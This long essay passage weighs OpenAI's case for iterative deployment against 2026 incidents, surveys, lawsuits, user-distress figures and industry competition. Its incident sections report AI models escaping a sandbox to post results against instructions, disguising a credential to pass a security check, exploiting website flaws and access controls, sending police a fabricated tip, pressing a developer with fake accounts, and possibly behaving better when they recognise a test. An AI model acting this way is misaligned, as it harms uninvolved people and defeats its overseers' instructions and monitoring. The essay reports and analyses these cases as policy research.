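In 2026, a much smaller group of users helped OpenAI discover a more worrying failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting some of its staff use it under monitoring.

Earlier models usually gave up when the limits of their sandbox got in the way, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on the website. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security check.

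OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. A model that works for days has more chances to find a weakness than one that works for an hour, and more time to lose track of its instructions. A sequence of steps can also be unacceptable even when each step can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

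OpenAI says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and of these cases, this one best supports premise 2. Real use revealed a failure that the tests had missed, and the company responded by stopping. It also found that when models improved on the new tests, they behaved more safely in later use. But no customer had access to the model, so the case supports limited internal use and provides little evidence about public release. OpenAI also had not applied the lessons to all its work, since it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in the same month.

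Even this small deployment affected outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people working on the benchmark had already used the method in their own entries. One entry came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. This did little harm because the method was a real improvement. If the model had posted someone's medical records, OpenAI would also have withdrawn them too late to keep others from seeing them.

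### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Other people bore more of the harm in the cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around fees and access controls to reach data, submitting sensitive forms, and evading limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

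In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

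An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who check such reports.

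Anthropic says the cases it disclosed had minimal impact, and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training as a result. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could be sure its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

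So Anthropic learned something, but the mistake burdened people who had not agreed to take part. People who use ChatGPT have at least accepted its terms and get an answer in return, whereas the Philadelphia police got a false lead and then had to search their records to find out what had happened to it. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale to the public for about nine months by July, so wide use evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will foresee even a fairly simple mistake.

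Some tests have themselves affected people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

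If testers connect a model to the real internet, it may harm strangers. If they cut it off or simulate the outside world, the model may notice and behave better than it otherwise would. The Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. This seems right, because testers can try to make a simulation more convincing, but they can't get a stranger's consent afterwards.

### Limited use or release to everyone

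The case of OpenAI's long-running model and Anthropic's website incidents both came to light without a public release. Heavy staff use and a restricted release were also enough for Anthropic to observe, as it wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task. In the GPT-4o case, release to everyone did expose the failure, but some of OpenAI's own testers had already sensed it. These cases support limited, monitored use more directly than they support release to everyone.

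Defenders of wide release can reasonably reply that some failures are too rare for a small group to find. If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a company would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A pilot with 10,000 people, each having one conversation a day, would take more than eight years to reach that number. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would reach it in less than six hours if each had one conversation a week. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a deployment simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure this rare too.

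The users also need to be varied. OpenAI's staff are unlikely to use a model the way a frightened patient or a fourteen-year-old would, and they may word their requests more carefully than most people. No group of employees resembles ChatGPT's users, who come, as OpenAI put it, from "every culture and context".

A company can collect a large number of records without a public release, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million records, mostly of tests, training and other internal work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found four incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet, and nothing else as serious. The records were much less varied than the public's conversations.

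Anthropic already knew about all four incidents by then, but it had been slow to find one of them. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, found three. The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August because the search had missed the set of records containing it. A failure can go unnoticed in a company's own records for months, and the public's conversations far outnumber the 141,000 records in that search.

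The argument from numbers also depends on how bad the failure is. With 900 million conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million would happen about 90 times a week. That may be tolerable if the failure is a badly wrong recipe, but if the model helps someone make a biological weapon, even one occurrence is too many. Wide release is therefore a reasonable way to find failures that are rare and mild, but for rare catastrophes a company has to rely on deliberate attacks by testers and on narrower access.

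Widening access in steps gives a company some of both advantages, but a step with no serious failures doesn't guarantee that the next will have none. If a company sees no serious failure in a million conversations, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in a million. A rate near that limit would still produce about 30 failures in the next 10 million conversations. Even this estimate assumes that the new users behave like the old ones and that the company notices every failure. The company could make the first assumption more plausible by choosing early volunteers who resemble the general public.

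### When users' reactions train the model

Premise 2 treats deployment as a way to observe a model. But if a company trains its next model on how people reacted to the last one, deployment also changes the models the company is trying to observe. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and users can have a similar influence without rating anything.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people keep a model's good answers and a company trains the next model on them. This can happen by accident when people post the answers they like on the web and the company later collects web text as training data.

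Researchers gave a small model 1,000 planning puzzles of each of three kinds, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the model's solutions and discarded the wrong ones, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. After five rounds of this, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles of each kind as at the start, and some of its plans were much longer than any it had found before.

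They also proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, each answer changes the model in proportion to its reward. If the answers people keep have a reward of one and the rest zero, the rejected answers have no effect, and the remaining changes point in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers. Users who choose what to share are therefore setting a reward that nobody has written down or checked.

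Rewarding correct solutions to a puzzle does no obvious harm. But people may also share an answer because it flatters them, or because the model agreed to something it should have refused. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training. They did not test this, and a program that checks puzzles is a poor substitute for millions of people with different tastes, so it is hard to say how strong the effect would be.

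A company can reduce the risk by keeping some measures of behaviour out of training and using them only to check the result. OpenAI could have done this for sycophancy in 2025. It was at least able to identify the ratings as a likely cause, because it had added them deliberately. A habit that a model had picked up from billions of words of answers other people liked best would be much harder to trace.

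## Whether gradual release gives society time to adapt

The third premise is about what everyone else learns from a new model. It combines two claims, that people and institutions adapt between releases and that mistakes made in the meantime cause only tolerable harm. Either could be true without the other. A country might pass good laws only after a disaster, or it might avoid one for years and learn nothing.

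### What adaptation would look like

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce AI risks. A company or government can change the model or restrict its use, for instance by blocking harmful requests, or it can adjust other parts of society, which the paper calls adaptation. The first approach becomes less practical as advanced AI gets cheaper to develop, because governments would have to oversee smaller and smaller developers. It also restricts good uses along with harmful ones.

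Suppose criminals clone the voice of a company's finance director and phone a clerk to ask for an urgent transfer. An AI company can try to stop its model from copying voices without permission. The clerk's employer can adapt by requiring staff to call back on a known number before sending any large sum. Calling back works whichever model produced the voice, including one that somebody downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

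Society has adapted if a given AI ability does less harm than it would have a year earlier. This is hard to measure because the abilities keep changing, but some indirect measures would help.

| Kind of adaptation | What one could measure |
|---|---|
| Public understanding | Whether people know what current models do badly, and whether they know it better after using one |
| Laws | Which duties are in force, and how often anyone enforces them |
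| Regulators' capacity | How soon a regulator's own staff can test a new model |
| Defences | How long serious software flaws go unpatched, and how often attempted frauds succeed |
| Schools and workplaces | What pupils can do without AI, and how many of an AI system's mistakes staff catch |

Counting new laws or training courses would be easier but less useful, because a law may go unenforced and a teacher may learn little from a course.

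Few studies measure adaptation directly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company had been unable to see Claude's effects outside its users' sessions, and it began surveying people about changes in their work only in April 2026. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* covers society more broadly. Most of its experts thought traditional coping, which relies on individual grit and adjusting after the fact, would not be enough. These opinions about the future don't show how well anyone is coping now.

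### Growth in users and the arrival of laws

It is easier to compare how fast people adopted AI with how fast governments responded. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million by October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer.

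| Date | Weekly users | Main responses since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | First international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply; California enacts its law on frontier models |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | California's law takes effect; a US executive order sets up voluntary federal review |

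By the time California's law took effect in January 2026, ChatGPT had been public for just over three years.

The comparison is a little unfair to legislators, because a law that takes three years to pass can cover every model released after it. The release of ChatGPT also improved at least one law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament added duties for developers of the kind of model behind ChatGPT. As premise 3 predicts, people saw a new technology, noticed a gap in the rules, and began to fill it before the technology became much more dangerous.

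Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI's risks remained voluntary. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Gradual release should ease this dilemma by supplying evidence sooner, but only if evidence about one model still applies to the models in use when the resulting law takes effect.

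In OpenAI's view, regulators' capacity has grown more slowly than the technology. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing body, and to require it to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI has an interest here, since it also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Still, the fact that it saw a need for this requirement three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch suggests that regulators have been slow to adapt. The agenda lists incident reporting among "more ambitious ideas" for later.

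OpenAI calls for teacher training, protected time for teachers to learn, and more research into how AI affects pupils' learning. These requests are sensible, but they suggest that schools were using AI before anyone knew much about its effects on them.

AI use also varies widely between countries, which the global figures don't show. According to Bengio and colleagues, over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For people who start late, the transition can be sudden even if a company releases its models gradually. Someone who has used ChatGPT since 2022 met its new abilities one at a time, but someone who signs up in 2026 may start with an agent that can send email and spend money.

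### What people learn from using AI

The best recent evidence that exposure informs people comes from two surveys conducted in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compared the views of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about what comes next.

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
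|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The agreement about the present is encouraging, since one might have expected people who build AI to know far more about its abilities than everyone else. But the surveys can't show that people's understanding came from using AI. They may have learned about it from the news or from their children. Following the same people from before they start using AI until some time afterwards would be a better test.

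Premise 3 also requires people to prepare for the next model, and the two groups disagree most about the future. In both groups, though, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, attributes the disagreement to experience, because Anthropic's staff work among AI agents all day and most people don't. If Zhou is right, experience does change people's expectations, but the experience that changes them most is available mainly inside AI companies. The staff could also be wrong, because they have chosen to bet on the technology and may assume the wider economy resembles their own workplace.

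Other surveys describe how people feel about AI more than what they understand. In 2024, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found experts far more enthusiastic than the public, although both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the public was growing more apprehensive. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. People may be growing more worried because they are learning about real dangers or because they have read more alarming headlines, and a survey of their fears can't show which.

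### Adaptation at one company

Anthropic is an example of how a workplace that uses AI heavily can adapt. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts.

Staff at one of the companies best placed to supervise AI could not keep up with what their agents produced. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The staff adapted by building tools to watch the agents' work, and managers began hiring more for judgement and less for technical knowledge. These changes are sensible, but they mean that staff leave some of the agents' output unread.

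An organisation's adaptation can also harm people outside it. Zhou reports that junior roles fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring. The company may have adjusted well, but a new graduate who hoped to work there has to look elsewhere. An AI company is also a poor guide to how a hospital or town council would adapt, since they have fewer engineers and more to lose from a mistake that nobody notices.

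### Users in distress

The second half of premise 3 is that mistakes stay tolerable while all this happens. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

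The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may have found help through one. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change substantially. To learn ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Staged release could help. If a company launched a major update in some regions a few weeks before others, outside researchers could compare calls to crisis lines between the two groups during the gap. They might need many regions to detect a small effect.

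OpenAI responded to what it found by working with more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for these conversations. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is uncertain.

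If the number of users is growing, the number of bad answers falls by a smaller percentage than the rate does. Suppose the rate fell by 65% while users rose from 800 million to 1.2 billion, and the share of people in distress stayed the same. The number of bad answers would fall by a little under half. That would still be a large improvement and a good example of learning from deployment. But OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release safety tests only nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

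### The lawsuits

Several families say the improvements came too late. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

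By December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about ancient philosophy, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he spoke of suicide. The court has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to his death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

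The families' cases depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would make the cases harder to win. The families reply that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these design choices are defects like any other.

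Some plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed people who never used it. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

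### States and the Federal Trade Commission

Governments have now taken up similar complaints. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. These too are allegations. OpenAI's policy agenda, published before the eight suits, supports laws that would require companies to check users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent audits.

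The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is at an earlier stage. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later the agency sent both companies subpoenas, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The contents of the subpoenas are less certain. Axios reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, but it relied on one unnamed person, as Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) points out.

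Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its model design. The FTC's subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law.

Whether mistakes have remained recoverable depends partly on who is harmed. Society can survive the harms alleged in these suits and correct their causes, which is probably what OpenAI meant in 2023 when it called the stakes "relatively low", but a family can't recover in the same way. The courts will decide how much, if anything, OpenAI owes the families. If the families lose, they will receive no compensation from the courts, even though lessons from their cases made later models safer for other people.

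### Consent

The Habib case also raises the question of consent. Mathias's father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT and said, "If my son knew that there was a risk ..." One family's experience can't show how well informed the public is, but it does show that a user can accept the terms of service without understanding the risks. A volunteer in a drug trial learns what the researchers are unsure about and can withdraw, and an independent committee can stop the trial. By contrast, when OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, the new version replaced the one people were already using.

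Learning from customers isn't wrong in itself. A restaurant that changes a recipe after complaints hasn't experimented on its diners. The objection that a company is experimenting on its customers is strongest when the company suspects that a model could cause serious harm, can't rule it out, and releases the model partly to find out.

Bystanders have agreed to even less. In November 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in California. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' AI agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs are seeking a court order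 rather than damages. The companies themselves have disclosed some of the incidents in the complaint, including the Hugging Face breach and the false tip to Philadelphia police. The court has not yet decided whether the companies broke California law.

Private development would not solve the problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police were both still in testing. A company that released nothing until it had built AGI could still cause accidents that harm strangers, and those strangers would know less about the cause. Public release at least lets people examine a model, complain about it, sue its maker and vote for stricter laws. The attorneys general could sue because millions of people had used ChatGPT and some had reported what happened.

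This is a good reply to people who would prefer secrecy, but a weaker one to people who want release on better terms. A company could offer a new model to adult volunteers first, tell them plainly which harms it has not ruled out, and promise compensation for any harm. It could also consult the public. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that there should be "public consultation for major decisions" about AGI, yet the framework under which it released Astra leaves the decision to the company's leaders.

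### A few months between releases

Some adaptation is quick. An employer can tell staff the same day to call back and confirm a request before transferring money, and in spring 2026 maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious software flaw. Schools, legislatures and courts take much longer. Fifteen months after the first family sued OpenAI in August 2025, the courts had not yet decided whether ChatGPT was legally a product. In that time, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

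Even finding out what people think can take longer than building the next model. Anthropic surveyed those 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and published the first results on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5.

Society doesn't have to start again with every model, though. The rule about ringing back will still work when voice cloning improves, and a good law on chatbots and children needn't be tied to a particular version. The time between releases therefore matters less than the time between new kinds of danger. The move from chatbots that give advice to agents that act on it brought a new kind of danger. People who had learned to check a chatbot's facts still had to learn which accounts to let an agent use.

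AI that improves itself could shorten the time between such changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that an AI system able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AI companies might need to slow down at critical moments to give society enough time to adapt. Releasing each model as soon as it is ready doesn't provide that time if models arrive faster.

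Before a release, a company that relied on premise 3 could name a condition outside the company that had to be met first. For a model with advanced hacking abilities, it might wait until maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic came closest to this with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start. But it released Fable 5 once it considered its own safeguards strong enough, although most of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched as of its May count.

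## Whether competition and revenue override caution

The fourth premise of OpenAI's argument is that a company will act on what it learns from deployment even when this puts it at a disadvantage. For example, a company that waits for society to adapt gives its rivals time to overtake it. The argument also depends on the safety lessons from each release being worth more than the time lost by speeding up the race to build AGI.

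### How a release shortens the time for safety work

When a company releases a popular model, it spends the revenue on chips and researchers for the next one. Investors see from the sales that there is a market, so they fund the company's rivals too. Those rivals learn from the product what is possible, and they lose customers if they don't respond. The company and its rivals then build more powerful models sooner than they otherwise would have.

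Suppose that making AGI safe would take one research team 45 months, and that AGI will arrive in 48 months if nobody releases anything. The team finishes just in time. If a release brings AGI forward to 36 months, the team doesn't finish in time. But the release also earns money, which could pay for a second team. Together, the two teams could do 72 months of work in those 36 months, more than the 45 needed.

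That works only if the teams can divide the work between them. Some research has to be done in sequence, because researchers must train a model, wait for it to fail in use, work out why, and then test a repair. If steps like these take up 40 of the 45 months, hiring more researchers won't get the work done in 36. So the dispute over racing is partly about whether safety research is limited by money or by time.

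### ChatGPT and the race that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI already sold similar models through its API, so the technology was not especially new. Google had kept its own chatbot from the general public, and Anthropic had been using the first version of Claude for research since the spring.

ChatGPT's popularity made it much harder for other companies to wait. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

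Both products looked rushed. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges.

In the GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, OpenAI reported asking expert forecasters how its release of the model might affect the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months, and publicising the model more quietly, would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent about seven months testing and improving GPT-4 since finishing its training, and it launched the model without the further delay.

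OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence for premise 4. It held back a finished product for seven months and paid for a study of whether selling it would harm the world, which few companies would do. But when the study suggested a costly change, OpenAI did not make it.

ChatGPT brought the race between AI companies forward, though nobody knows by how much. It probably didn't create the race, because Google and Anthropic both had chatbots and one of them would presumably have released something popular eventually. Later releases may matter less, because investors were learning in 2022 that people would pay for a chatbot, and they would learn little from another good model in 2026. A release that puts one company clearly ahead could still provoke its rivals.

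### What the money pays for

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

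Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Fortune reports that the shares were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion.

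The companies' defenders say their revenue pays for safety. OpenAI's new monitoring of its research uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a company with no revenue would struggle to afford that. Anthropic could double the number of people working on safeguards before releasing Fable 5 because it had other teams to take them from.

A successful company may also influence others. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and says these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company without a leading model would probably not have had the same effect.

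Based on the third-quarter figures, OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in, so it depends on investors who expect it to grow. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can respond to a delayed model by selling their shares the same morning. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors, is meant to protect it from this pressure, but the Trust has not yet had to do so for long at a listed company.

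One way to test which view is right is to look at how a company divides its money as it grows. If revenue supports safety, spending on safety should rise at least as fast as spending on more capable models. In the best-known example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

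Another possible test is how a company acts when caution conflicts with sales. If it delays a model only when it has no rival to worry about, the influence it gains from its revenue isn't worth much.

### OpenAI's pause

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after models it was testing internally breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

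The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed this work item by item to decide what could safely resume. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, were still on hold. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

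Much other work continued during OpenAI's pause, including smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the pause as "narrower than the word implies".

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. That run was for future versions of Astra, not the one it launched, so the longest part of the pause affected a model OpenAI was not yet ready to sell. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release. Outsiders can't work out how long that delay was, because the planned release date was unclear when Axios first reported the slowdown.

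The cost is also unclear, because OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in about $109 million a day that quarter, so even the higher figure is less than four hours' revenue. The estimate excludes the cost of delayed research, which was probably far higher.

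OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require one as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, but Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were good enough.

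OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much from pausing part of its work for a few weeks. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best model. A leading company can evidently pause briefly without losing its place, which makes it harder for other companies to argue that even a short pause would set them back too far.

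OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for caution too. Several senior people who worked on safety had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more researchers would have left. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company can fall behind by ignoring their worries and losing them, just as it can by delaying a product. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks a company should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety.

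The pause supports a modest form of premise 4. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay after learning something alarming, but it has not yet had to choose between caution and a serious loss of business.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that let them relax their safeguards because of what a competitor does.

Under a rule dating from April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

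Anthropic's rule was much narrower in the 2023 version of its policy. GovAI explains that it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version covered any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would urge the US government to act.

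Such rules have a sensible reason behind them. If anyone can already get instructions for a poison from one company's model, another company does little good by blocking the same request and may drive honest customers to the less careful firm.

Judging each release only by how much risk it adds can lower everyone's standards a little at a time. Suppose one company's careless release creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe. A second company relaxes its filters and adds 0.1 percentage points, which it can fairly call small. If nine more companies do the same, the chance doubles to 2%, although each of the ten added little. Companies also keep many details of their safeguards secret, so each may underestimate how careful the others are.

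OpenAI's checks would help with this, particularly the public announcement. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had meaningfully increased.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer criticized all the developers' frameworks for letting a company apply its rules less strictly if its competitors don't follow similar ones.

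In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2026, Anthropic was the most obvious candidate for that help, but OpenAI was advertising a model that beat Anthropic's.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

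Anthropic's original policy stated that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

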